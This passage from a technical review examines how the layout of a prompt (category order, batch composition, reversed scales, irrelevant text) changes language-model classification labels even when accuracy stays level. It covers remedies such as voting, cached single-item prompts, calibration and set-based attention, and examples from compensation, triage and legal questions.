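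They also kept only the messages on which two human annotators agreed, which removes many of the messages whose labels were most likely to change. None of their changes reordered the codebook's categories or the messages. They call experimental economics a best case, because the players write under fixed rules about a narrow subject. The study is good evidence that a researcher should spend time on definitions before worrying about bullet points. It does not show whether a complete codebook makes labels independent of layout, and He and colleagues' models stayed sensitive to category order even with the longer codebook.

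### People given the same changes

A classifier that applies the definitions is an ideal that human coders don't fully meet either. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five language models the same altered instructions for rating offensiveness and naming emotions. Each person saw only one version of a task, and each text received ten human ratings under each of ten versions of the instructions. The models answered 100 times per text and version.

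Reversing the labels, so that the list began with "very offensive" instead of "not offensive at all", shifted the human ratings by a statistically significant amount. Replacing the five labels with a scale from 1 to 7 shifted them more. Shuffling the emotion labels did not significantly change people's answers. But the reversal result is fragile, because it was barely significant at the 5% level and was one of nine tests on that task. The test also treated all texts as independent although each person rated 20 of them, so one unusually strict rater would shift 20 ratings together.

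Li and colleagues measured how far each version moved the distribution of answers from the original. The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but the human distributions came from ten ratings and the models' from 100, and having fewer ratings increases the distance by adding noise. The distances varied far more between versions for models (a standard deviation of 0.14) than for people (0.03), so the models seem to have reacted more to the particular change, though noise in the human ratings may have hidden some differences. Reiter and colleagues found a similar pattern in their comparison on hate-speech tweets.

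A changed answer doesn't show that a model lacks an ability that human coders have, because people who understand a codebook can also be swayed by order. The model's sensitivity still matters, since a newspaper that uses one prompt for every comment applies that prompt's quirks to all of them, whereas a group of moderators will not all share the same quirks.

The remaining premise, that labels differ by more than chance, has to be measured. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of classifications changed at least once over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt. An audit that runs each layout once can't rule out such variation. Xie and Alanwar's tests can, because the share of harm and grading decisions that changed was at least 4 percentage points higher with new batches than with any trivial edit.

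### Why accuracy can stay level

Accuracy counts errors without recording which comments they fall on. With two possible labels, a comment flips exactly when one layout gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates under the two layouts, and e_AB the share of comments that both get wrong. Then a share e_A − e_AB is wrong only under A, and e_B − e_AB only under B. Adding the two gives the flip rate:

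F = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB

If each layout has 20% errors and 12.5% of the comments are wrong under both, F is 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.25, or 15%. For the newspaper's 200 comments, this means:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 145 | 15 |
| Wrong under A | 15 | 25 |

Both layouts are 80% accurate, with 40 errors each, and 30 labels differ. At the same accuracy, the number of differing labels could be anywhere from 0, if the layouts shared all their errors, to 80, if they shared none. Xie and Alanwar use the same calculation and note that at their models' error rates (20% to 38%), equal accuracy is compatible with any flip rate from zero to a maximum of 41% to 74%, depending on the model and task.

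The identity also gives a lower limit on the average error rate, which can be calculated without knowing the correct labels. Since e_AB can't be negative, the two error rates must add up to at least F. If 15% of the answers flip, the average error rate is at least 7.5%, provided that every comment has one correct label. This limit still holds with three or more labels, but the formula for F needs an extra term for comments that get two different wrong labels.

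### How small shifts produce many flips

A layout change can alter many labels while moving the model's underlying assessments only slightly. In the threshold model of Xie and Alanwar, every comment has a hidden score, and the model labels it harmful if the score lies above a cut-off. Most of the variation in scores comes from the comments. The rest comes from the context, meaning a comment's slot, its neighbours and their order. If D is the context's share of the variance, a comment's scores in two random contexts have a correlation of 1 − D. Assuming normal distributions and a cut-off at the median, so that half of the comments count as harmful, the flip rate is

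F = arccos(1 − D) / π

with the angle in radians. A context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. For small D the formula is close to √(2D)/π, so flips grow with the square root of the variance. The reason is simple. A push of a given size flips mainly the comments that lie within about that distance of the cut-off, and their number grows in proportion to the push. The variance is the square of the push.

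When the category is rarer, fewer comments lie near the cut-off. If a tenth of the comments count as harmful and layout accounts for 1% of the variance, changing the layout flips about 2% of all decisions. But half of those flips remove a flag, so about one in ten flagged comments loses its flag.

Such shifts barely change the AUC, because it falls in proportion to the context's share of the variance, not to the square root of that share. A validation study can therefore find almost the same AUC even when a tenth of the model's decisions differ.

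When Xie and Alanwar fitted the threshold model to the five smaller language models, the context's share was 6% to 24% on harm and grading and less than 1% on star ratings. They then tested the threshold model's predictions against results not used in the fit. Over six batches, 24.5% to 49.9% of items received mixed decisions on harm and grading, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Over fifteen batches, the threshold model underestimated the share of mixed items by 1.8 percentage points. Xie and Alanwar suggest that context affects some items more than others, whereas the threshold model assumes the same effect for all.

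### Irrelevant text and single questions

Adding text to a prompt without rearranging it can also change a model's answers while its accuracy stays stable. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of invented words made of random letters in front of exam and trivia questions. They collected 20 answers to each question without the extra text and 20 with it, mostly from models with reasoning mode off. The table gives results in percentage points for up to 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

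| Model | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Chance alone would produce a "worst tenth", since a model will always do worse on some questions the second time. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by drawing both sets of answers at random from those without extra text, and subtracted it from the last two columns. The remainder is a real effect of meaningless text, which made some questions harder for a model and others easier.

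Çelebi and Penczynski added irrelevant text to their codebooks, found no significant change in GPT-5.4's accuracy, and took this as a sign that such models filter out irrelevant information. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5.4 results show that nearly unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of filtering. However, the tasks differ. Many of the answers that got worse on MMLU-Pro contained new calculation errors, and labeling hate speech involves no calculation. Adding text also differs from changing the layout.

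The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models, so a question that became harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another. Three models' judgments of whether each question was ambiguous were also unrelated to the size or direction of the changes. A model's uncertainty without the extra text modestly predicted the size of the change (a correlation of 0.21 when uncertainty and change were measured on separate answers), but not whether the model would do better or worse.

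### What might cause the flips

Several explanations of order effects are plausible, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline items | The same items flip after any small change | Compare flips after a reordering with flips after an unrelated edit |
| Left-to-right processing | Text before an item matters more than text after it | Reorder only the earlier or only the later comments, with the written labels held fixed |
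| Position habits | Flips favour the label or item in a certain place | Rotate the list and count moves toward each place |
| Reliance on label names | Labels follow the names even when the definitions change | Rename the labels or swap their definitions |

Borderline items explain much of the change in labels, since the items that Xie and Alanwar's models labeled with low confidence flipped more often than the others. But some confidently labeled items flipped too. For example, the grade for the student's answer about the range of tolerance changed between batches, although the model was confident each time. Zhang and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fixed set of borderline items. For GPT-5.4, different kinds of irrelevant text affected partly the same MMLU-Pro questions (an average correlation of 0.37), but 10 tokens and 10,000 tokens of invented words affected largely different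 ones (0.08).

A "borderline" comment may be unclear to any reader, or it may lie near one particular model's cut-off. The lack of correlation between models suggests that the model's own cut-off matters more, at least for exam questions. Hate speech may be different, because more of the comments are unclear to people too.

*Left-to-right processing* means that a decoder-only model processes each comment without the text that follows it. Later text can still affect the labels, which come at the end, but it is expected to affect them less than earlier text does. The best evidence so far comes from Xie and Alanwar's experiment, where reordering the other items changed far fewer decisions in the first slot than in later ones. An item in the first slot has no other item before it, and it also gets its label before any other label exists. Either fact could make its label more stable.

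One of their edits separates the effect of the order of the texts from the effect of the labels already written. They left the prompt unchanged but made the model label the target item first instead of thirteenth or last, and 6% to 22% of decisions changed. The model had processed the texts in the same order as before, so that order can't explain the changes. The labels it would otherwise have written first must account for at least part of them, along with the unusual order of the answer. No one has yet run the test in the table, which would measure the effect of the texts alone.

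A *position habit* is a tendency to favour a place in a list regardless of which option is there. The small model Laya clearly has one, since it gave very different probabilities to 12 options with identical descriptions. If the newspaper's model had such a habit, reversing the permitted labels would produce flips mostly in one direction. But a position habit can't be the main cause of the flips in batches, because most of them occurred when the neighbours changed places while the item's slot and the list of ratings stayed the same. It also can't by itself explain the effect of irrelevant text, which left the answer options in their original order.

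*Reliance on label names* is a poor explanation of flips. A model that used only the word PROTEST and ignored its definition should give the same label when the definitions change places, so its errors would be the same in every layout. Reliance on names could contribute indirectly if the model weighed names against definitions and the layout affected the balance, but no experiment has tested that.

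### Whether a flip points to an error

When there are two possible labels and both layouts are equally accurate, each layout is wrong on half of the comments whose labels flip. In the table of 200 comments, layout A is wrong on 15 of the 30 comments that flip and on 25 of the 170 that don't, or about 15%. An editor with time to check only 30 comments would therefore catch more errors by choosing the ones that flipped. But 25 of layout A's 40 errors would remain, because both layouts made them.

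In this example, using flips to predict errors under layout A gives an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. More elaborate warnings have had similar AUCs on real data. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had panels of 5 to 17 language models judge the answers in five sets of test items by majority vote. They then ranked the verdicts by a risk score that combines the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between individual judges and the rest, and, where available, sensitivity to changes such as swapping the two answers. The score's AUC for finding wrong verdicts ranged from 0.63 to 0.79.

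The two highest values, 0.79 and 0.73, are not evidence about sensitivity, because the panels evidently judged each item in those two sets in only one version. The number of observations in each set equals the number of items times the number of judges. On the other three sets, the score ranged from 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for the best of four simpler measures. Ba and colleagues' smallest set had only 40 test items, and its results varied widely between trials. Instability therefore seems to be a real but weak sign of error on single items, and a model's uncertainty may already provide much of the same information.

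### What a passed test leaves open

A classifier that labels every comment NOT HATE passes every layout test, and it is 90% accurate if a tenth of the comments are hate speech. A filter that flags any comment containing the word "foreigners" also passes, although it would flag "Foreigners are welcome on our buses". Both pass without using the codebook, because their labels depend on nothing but the comment. The three premises imply that a changed label reveals an outside influence, but not that the definitions produced an unchanged one.

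Halterman and Keith designed two tests of whether a model follows a codebook's definitions or relies on its category names. The *renamed-label test* keeps the definitions but replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on. The *swapped-label test* keeps the names but moves each to a different definition. If the Pakistan codebook attached the name RIOT to the definition of an assassination, a model that followed the definitions would label an assassination RIOT. Unlike a test of category order, both tests require examples whose correct labels are known. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both tests than with the original codebook.

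He and colleagues ran the same tests on their 15 categories of political action. The last two columns show the F1 score, weighted by how common each category is.

| Prompt | Kappa across three orders | F1 with neutral names | F1 with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact codebook | 0.743 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.782 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Enriched codebook, step-by-step reasoning | 0.745 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
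| One worked example per category, no definitions | 0.668 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

The enriched codebook gave the most stable labels under reordering but did worse than the compact one when the names changed, which a test of order alone would have missed. The scores with neutral names also show that the models used the definitions to some extent, since they did far worse with worked examples alone.

The very low scores with swapped names should be interpreted more cautiously. In one example, the swapped codebook used the name AID for the definition of a threat, and the model labeled a text about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree THREATEN instead of AID. But He and colleagues renamed only the headings of the codebook entries. The instructions still classified a "protest to request" as PROTEST, and some definitions still referred to other categories by their old names. A model that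 answered THREATEN or PROTEST may have relied on the words' usual meanings, or it may have followed the unchanged parts of a contradictory prompt. The study did not test human coders, who might also make mistakes if "aid" suddenly meant a threat.

Larger models may rely less on category names. In Lin's experiment with made-up names, GPT-5.5 classified every message correctly, so it must have used the definitions. The experiment doesn't show whether it would follow the definition or the word's usual meaning when a codebook defines a familiar word, such as "protest", in an unusual way.

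Halterman and Keith also checked whether a model changes its label when it should. They added a note to a category in the codebook saying that it doesn't apply to documents that discuss an elephant, and added "And we also support elephants" to the document. They had four combinations of original and altered codebook and document, and the model should reject the category only when both the note and the elephant are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly. A model that ignored the note would give the same label in all four cases, so it would get a perfect score on a test that scores models on keeping their labels unchanged.

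## Ways to make classifications less dependent on layout

If a comment's label depends on the order of its batch, the newspaper can run the batch in several orders and keep each comment's most frequent label. It can also classify comments one at a time, correct the model's probabilities, look for a prompt that gives more consistent labels, or change the model so that certain changes of order cannot affect its labels. None of these remedies works for every layout change.

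### Voting over several orders

*BatchPrompt* (Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues, 2024) uses voting to label batches of items more accurately. The method shuffles the items in a batch, has the model label them all, repeats this up to nine times, and keeps each item's most frequent label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 320 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

| Votes | GPT-3.5, 32 per prompt | GPT-4, 32 per prompt | GPT-4, 64 per prompt |
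|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 87.8 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 89.7 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 77.2 | 90.6 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 81.0 | 90.6 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 77.8 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| One question per prompt | 86.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

The 86.3% in the last column is 4.3 points below 90.6%, though Lin and colleagues call it competitive. GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed well below its accuracy on single questions, and it was lower with nine votes than with seven.

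Voting only helps with items that the model gets right in more than half of the orders. If it labels a comment correctly in 40% of orders, a majority of nine independent votes is correct only 27% of the time. The label also remains unstable, since two majorities of nine disagree 39% of the time, compared with 48% for two single runs. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) reports the same limitation for voting over the order of answer options. Voting raised the accuracy of InternLM-20B but lowered that of Llama 2 7B.

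Nine rounds of these questions would take about 32% more input tokens than asking each question separately. Lin and colleagues therefore added early stopping. The model marks each answer as confident or not, and a question leaves the batch once it has received the same confident answer twice in a row. With up to five rounds and 32 questions per prompt, GPT-4 used 28% as many input tokens as it did with separate prompts and got one more question right. But a question can also leave the batch too soon, with a wrong answer. On a task about whether one text implies another, the best accuracy was 92.9% without early stopping and 91.7% with it.

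These results concern accuracy, whereas Xie and Alanwar measured how many flips remain after voting. They had their five smaller models label every batch from two random partitions in nine orders, then compared the majority labels between the partitions. On harm and grading, majorities over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips, five orders left 60% to 69%, and nine orders, which require nine times as many runs as a single order, left 52% to 60%.

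Voting over several orders of the same batch still leaves many flips, for two reasons. First, reordering a batch doesn't change which comments are in it. According to the threshold model that Xie and Alanwar fitted to these runs, 4.5% to 8.9% of decisions would still differ between different ways of dividing the comments into batches, after any number of reorderings. Second, a vote ignores how close each decision was. Even if it made no difference which other comments were in the batch, the model predicts that nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the flips. Averaging the underlying scores would leave 34% to 37%, close to the one third expected if flips shrink with the square root of the number of runs. In practice, averaging the probabilities over nine orders left 49% to 60% of the flips, hardly better than voting.

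### Why averaging leaves a systematic shift

The newspaper could instead vote over entirely new batches, which also varies the neighbouring comments. This makes labels more repeatable, but it does not bring them back to the labels that the comments get alone. Write the score of a comment in a random batch as b + e, where b is its average score over all batches and e is the deviation in this one. The mean over M batches is

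b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_M) / M

The second term shrinks toward zero as M grows, but b stays the same. Using more batches therefore doesn't change the difference b − a, where a is the comment's score when it is alone.

Taking a majority vote over several batches can make disagreement with the single-item label more likely. Suppose the model labels a comment HATE when it is alone but in only 30% of random batches. A single batch then disagrees with the single-item label 70% of the time, and the majority label from fifteen batches disagrees 95% of the time. This explains why fifteen-batch majorities came only slightly closer to the single-item decisions in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. After they adjusted the threshold so that both methods flagged the same number of items, 7.9% to 13.5% of decisions still differed.

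After the adjustment, the single-item decisions differed from a majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, about as often as another random batch did (11.0%). A prompt with one comment therefore seems to be about as unusual a context as one more batch, so the shift doesn't show that the batches are wrong.

### One item per prompt with a cached prefix

Putting each comment in its own prompt rules out any influence from other comments or their labels. The newspaper then has to send the codebook with every comment, but the server does not have to process it every time. With *prefix caching*, the server stores the results for the opening text that many prompts share, the *prefix*, and reuses them. This works because a decoder-only model processes each token without using the text that follows it.

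Let S be the number of tokens in the shared text, L the number in one comment, k the number of comments per batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per comment as

c·S + L for one comment per prompt with a cache, and S/k + L for a batch without one.

The single-comment prompt is cheaper when c is below 1/k. Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, as does OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and later models, so c is 0.1 or less. The next table shows the cost per post, in tokens at the normal input price, for the 2,083-token codebook on political violence in Pakistan and posts of 29 tokens.

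| Method | No cache | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|
| One post per prompt | 2,112 | 237 |
| 25 posts per prompt | 112 | 37 |
| 25 posts per prompt, nine orders | 1,011 | 336 |

Separate prompts with a cache cost about twice as much as uncached batches, but less than voting over nine orders. The table leaves out the cost of output and cache writes.

Caching also weakens the case for BatchPrompt. Judging by the token counts Lin and colleagues report for their yes-or-no questions, the shared text had about 1,060 tokens and each question about 143. With a cached prefix, separate prompts would have cost as much as about 80,000 input tokens, compared with 108,000 for five rounds of voting with early stopping.

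Anthropic and OpenAI cache a prefix only if it meets a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model. The newspaper's codebook is only a few sentences long, far too short to be cached. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can cache prefixes of any length, and c is then close to zero.

All the shared text also has to come first. Anthropic's sample moderation prompts and Xie and Alanwar's prompts put some of their shared text after the items, so both would need rearranging. This rearrangement is itself a layout change and may change some labels.

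Putting each text in its own prompt leaves other parts of the layout in place, such as the order of the codebook, the questions and the permitted labels. In a study by He and colleagues, models were sensitive to category order even though they read one news text at a time. Very small models are unstable even with a single short comment. Renaming the comment's key changed 24.2% of the decisions of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 1.1% of the decisions of the 8-billion-parameter version.

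Separate prompts can also reduce accuracy somewhat. On the harm task, the AUC of Xie and Alanwar's four larger models was 0.011 to 0.057 higher in batches, because the models gave many comments the same rating when they rated them one at a time.

### Correcting the probabilities

If a layout makes a model favour one label across the board, a simple correction may be enough. *Batch calibration* subtracts a label's average log-probability from its log-probability for the comment in question:

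score(y, x) = log p(y | x) − (1/B) · Σᵢ log p(y | xᵢ)

One way to adjust for layout is to subtract each label's average score across a batch of B comments from its score for each comment, then choose the label with the higher adjusted score. The model still labels each comment in a separate prompt, and the batch is used only to calculate the averages. If moving the codebook gives HATE the same advantage for every comment, subtracting the averages removes that advantage. It cannot remove an effect that pushes some comments toward HATE and others away from it.

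*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three others on 52 tasks and eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. It varied spacing, capital letters, separators and option symbols, but not the order of the parts, and measured the spread in accuracy across ten formats. The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples.

Batch calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. *Template ensembles*, which average the label probabilities over several formats, reduced the spread for four but lowered accuracy, partly because one bad format could spoil the average. *Sensitivity-aware decoding*, which penalizes answers that change when random words in the input are replaced, ranked last for correctness. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy most but reduced the spread for only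 one model.

Batch calibration pushes the labels toward equal shares, which is a weakness when classifying hate speech. If the typical comment has a 2% probability of being labeled HATE, the correction will label a comment with a 10% probability HATE, because that is five times the typical value. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one category account for 90% of the examples, batch calibration fell below the uncorrected baseline in their ranking of methods.

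The study also found that comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels gave steadier results than having the model write its answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with compared probabilities. Invalid answers probably explain part of this gap, because the study counted any written answer that didn't exactly match a label as wrong. Constrained decoding would also prevent invalid answers.

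Many commercial services do not give access to the probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues therefore took a majority vote over formats for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of the tasks. They did not count flips, but the average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy.

Corrections did less well when Wang and colleagues reversed the rating scale. *Contextual calibration* estimates a model's bias toward each label from an input without content, such as "N/A". *PriDe* estimates its bias toward each option symbol. Both then correct the answers for that bias. With Qwen3-8B, PriDe raised the flip rate by 0.7 percentage points. Contextual calibration raised it by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

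A fixed correction for each number probably fails because the model tends to treat high numbers as good, which pushes positive reviews toward 5 and negative reviews toward 1. The same correction can't undo pushes in opposite directions. Averaging the predictions from both directions of the scale does make the result independent of the direction, but it doubles the computation and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points.

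One comparison-based method, which Wang and colleagues call listwise-compare, lowered the flip rate by 18.1 points and accuracy by only 0.7. Their method of comparing texts in pairs raised the flip rate by 27.8 points and lowered accuracy by 8.9, so comparing texts does not by itself reduce flips. These figures come from the three datasets with more than two categories, while the figures for the corrections come from all five. They could compare listwise-compare with ordinary prompts only on the reversed scale, so its effect under other layout changes is unknown.

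### Choosing a steadier prompt

Another approach is to search for a good layout and keep it. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) describes a way to do this without labeled test data. The method tries all 24 orders of four worked examples on automatically generated texts and keeps the four orders with the highest entropy scores. An order scores low if it leads the model to give nearly every text the same label. The selected orders gave higher and less variable accuracy across text classification datasets. Keeping one order makes the labels more repeatable, but they still depend on the order chosen.

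A prompt chosen for one model may also work less well with another. Wang and colleagues assembled a prompt to minimize Qwen3-8B's flips under a reversed scale, then used it with three other models. The table shows each model's flip rate minus Qwen3-8B's with the same prompt, in percentage points.

| Model | Normal prompt | Prompt chosen for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.9 | +5.4 |
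| Gemma 3 12B | −2.9 | +2.9 |
| Granite 4 8B | −3.3 | −2.8 |

The change of prompt was 4.5 points less favourable for Ministral than for Qwen3-8B, 5.8 points less for Gemma and 0.5 points less for Granite. Some loss is expected, because a prompt selected on one model partly fits that model's quirks.

The chosen prompt also had side effects. When the worked examples were placed after the test text, Gemma's flip rate was 15.1 points lower than Qwen3-8B's with the normal prompt but 17.8 points higher with the chosen prompt. If the newspaper changed models, it would have to repeat its layout tests, including tests of changes that the prompt was not chosen to resist.

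### Building invariance into the model

Some methods mathematically guarantee that the order of certain parts of the prompt doesn't matter. A decoder-only model gets information about order from each token's position number and from the *attention mask*, which determines which other tokens each token can draw on, normally only earlier ones. The model otherwise combines information from the tokens by adding it up, so their order makes no difference.

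*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces *set-based prompting*. Within a chosen part of the prompt, this method starts every option at the same position number and prevents the model from using one option's text when it processes another. The table shows this for a short prompt with the options "rude" and "very polite", treating each word as one token.

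| Token | Usual position | Earlier tokens it can use | Position in a set | Earlier tokens it can use in a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | 1 | None | 1 | None |
| rude | 2 | Choose | 2 | Choose |
| very | 3 | Choose, rude | 2 | Choose |
| polite | 4 | Choose, rude, very | 3 | Choose, very |
| Answer | 5 | All | 4 | All |

If the options change order, each word in the set keeps its position number and can still use the same words. The word "Answer" then receives the same sum, so the model's answer cannot change.

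The method needs no training, but it gives the model input unlike anything in its training data. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions with models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. On common-sense questions, accuracy stayed within the range given by two ordinary orders of the answer options for every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct. On exam questions, they compared the method with all 24 orders for some of the models. The Llama 2 models did at least as well with the method as with a mid-ranked order, while Llama 3 did about as badly as with its worst order.

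Numbering the options improved accuracy, but the guarantee no longer held because the numbers imply an order. The newspaper's numbered comments would have the same problem.

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, retrain the model to process options as an unordered set. They first remove all position numbers and let every token in the prompt draw on every other, which leaves the model with an unordered bag of words. They then restore the word order within each option by numbering every option from the same starting point. Finally, they add a mask that prevents tokens in one option from drawing on tokens in another. Without it, the model could not distinguish "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from "Paris is awful" and "London is great", since both pairs have the same words at the same positions.

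They tested each step with Gemma 2B on school science questions. The ordinary fine-tuned model averaged 55.2% accuracy but answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in *every* order. The bag of words scored 32.1%, the version with restored numbering 51.3%, and the complete Set-LLM 57.8%. These three scores were the same in every order. Additional training on general instructions raised Set-LLM's score to 65.0%. An ordinary model with the same training scored about 60% when a majority vote over all orders decided its answer.

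Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM is designed to give the same answer whatever the order of the options. A vote over all orders does the same, except when there is a tie, but it takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Across five models and four datasets, a single Set-LLM run beat that vote in 16 of 20 cases. Rounding errors at lower precision could still make the order matter, so Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models with 32-bit numbers, which is slower. They tested only multiple-choice questions.

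Neither method makes the comments in a batch independent of each other. The text after a set can depend on all of its members, and the model writes its labels one after another. Xie and Alanwar point out that independence requires the model to compute each label from only the shared instructions and one comment, with position numbers that don't depend on the comment's slot. This amounts to running separate prompts in parallel.

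A codebook's categories would be a more suitable set, but neither study tested long codebook entries. Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial services don't have.

### Training for consistency

Fine-tuning on many layouts might teach a model to ignore them, but the evidence is mixed. Seleznyov and colleagues' fine-tuning on varied formats made accuracy steadier for only one of eight models. They also tried adding a penalty for inconsistent answers:

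L = CE₁ + CE₂ + β · JS

CE₁ and CE₂ measure the errors on two versions of a prompt, JS measures how much their label probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Fine-tuning with the penalty gave a larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning without it. When the training data came from a different source than the test tasks, even fine-tuning on varied formats lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model with two examples.

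Training has worked better when combined with a change to the model. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) fine-tuned models on prompts in the set-based format to make that format familiar. They report significantly better accuracy and robustness to the order of answer options, on the kind of exam questions used in training and on two other sets of multiple-choice questions.

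## Stability tests for high-stakes decisions

A classification is high-stakes if the label decides something for a person, if an error is hard to reverse, or if nobody checks the label before it takes effect. The stakes depend on how the label is used, not on how difficult the task is. If the newspaper's model hides a harmless comment and an editor restores it an hour later, the mistake does little harm. The same label does more harm if it automatically closes the reader's account. Similarly, a grade of "partially correct" matters little in a practice quiz, but in an entrance exam it can lose a student a place.

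Few published tests of high-stakes decisions change only the prompt's layout; most also reword the text or change how much of it the model sees.

### Compensation for bank customers

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested three systems on American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Each system chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy, and a payment. The systems were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated city dweller. All figures in the table are percentages.

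| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions that receive a payment | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 or 11.4 |
| Pairs of versions with different payment decisions | 3.8 | 6.3 | 2.6–3.3 |
| Complaints with mixed payment decisions over 36 styles | 14.6 | 22.9 | 10.0–12.6 |
| Chance that a payment disappears in another style | 22 | 28 | 11–19 |

Priest set Jev's threshold so that Jev paid as often as the GPT model it was compared with. The last row follows from the first two. For GPT-4o mini, 3.8% of pairs disagree, so in half that many, 1.9%, the first version gets a payment and the second doesn't. That is 22% of the 8.6% of cases that get a payment. A disagreement rate of 3.8% sounds low mainly because payments are rare.

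Priest varied the order of the three remedies only for Jev. The study compared Jev's answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The distance averaged 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, 0.058 when the options were reversed, and 0.091 between two rewrites in the same style. Option order therefore had an effect beyond chance, but rewording had a larger one, which an audit of layout alone would have missed. Averaging over all six orders reduced disagreement about payments only from 3.3% to 3.2%.

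Some of the disagreement may have been justified, because the rewrites occasionally changed a fact. One language model flagged material changes in 3.3% of a sample of rewrites, and another flagged them in 11.7%. But when Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o mini's decisions still differed 94% as often as before. Some of the disagreement was also due to chance. When GPT-4o mini judged identical texts again on a later day, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them, even at a temperature of 0.

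### Emergency triage

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models read conversations between a nurse and a patient and rate the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. Language models generated 425 of the conversations, and clinicians wrote another 50. They measured agreement with the correct level using a version of kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

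These conversations begin with four turns about the patient's reason for coming to hospital. When Srirag and colleagues moved those turns to the end, all six models' agreement with the correct level returned to its original value once they had the whole conversation. Shuffling all the question-and-answer pairs changed the agreement for every model, but a nurse's later questions may refer to earlier answers, so a shuffled conversation may lose information. Neither result shows how many individual patients got a different level.

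Poor accuracy was a far larger problem than order. In another test, models and clinicians could decide when they had enough information. On 50 conversations, the best model reached a kappa of 0.295, while each of three clinicians reached at least 0.887. The models mostly chose the second and third levels of urgency. A model that assigns nearly every patient a middle level can give the same labels under almost any reordering and still delay care for the sickest patients.

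### Legal questions

In two American cases, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are fit for such questions. They asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, putting the question in nine ways for each dispute. Two pairs of questions differ only in layout. In one pair, "yes or no?" becomes "no or yes?", and in the other, the two lettered answers are swapped. Asking whether someone is *not* covered is a different kind of test, because a consistent model should then reverse its answer.

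Purushothama and colleagues conclude that slight changes to the question's format can lead to very different answers, and that the models' judgments correlate at best moderately with those of ordinary people. They add that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. If a model supports the insurer in seven of the nine forms, the customer's lawyer can pick one of the other two and show the court only that result. Random flips favour neither side, but a lawyer who can choose the prompt can pick one that favours the client.

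A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win. Even at temperature 0, each model sometimes changed its answer when asked the same question again. These models are now old, but the results show why a stability test on legal questions needs a noise floor, which measures how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

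### Content moderation and model judges

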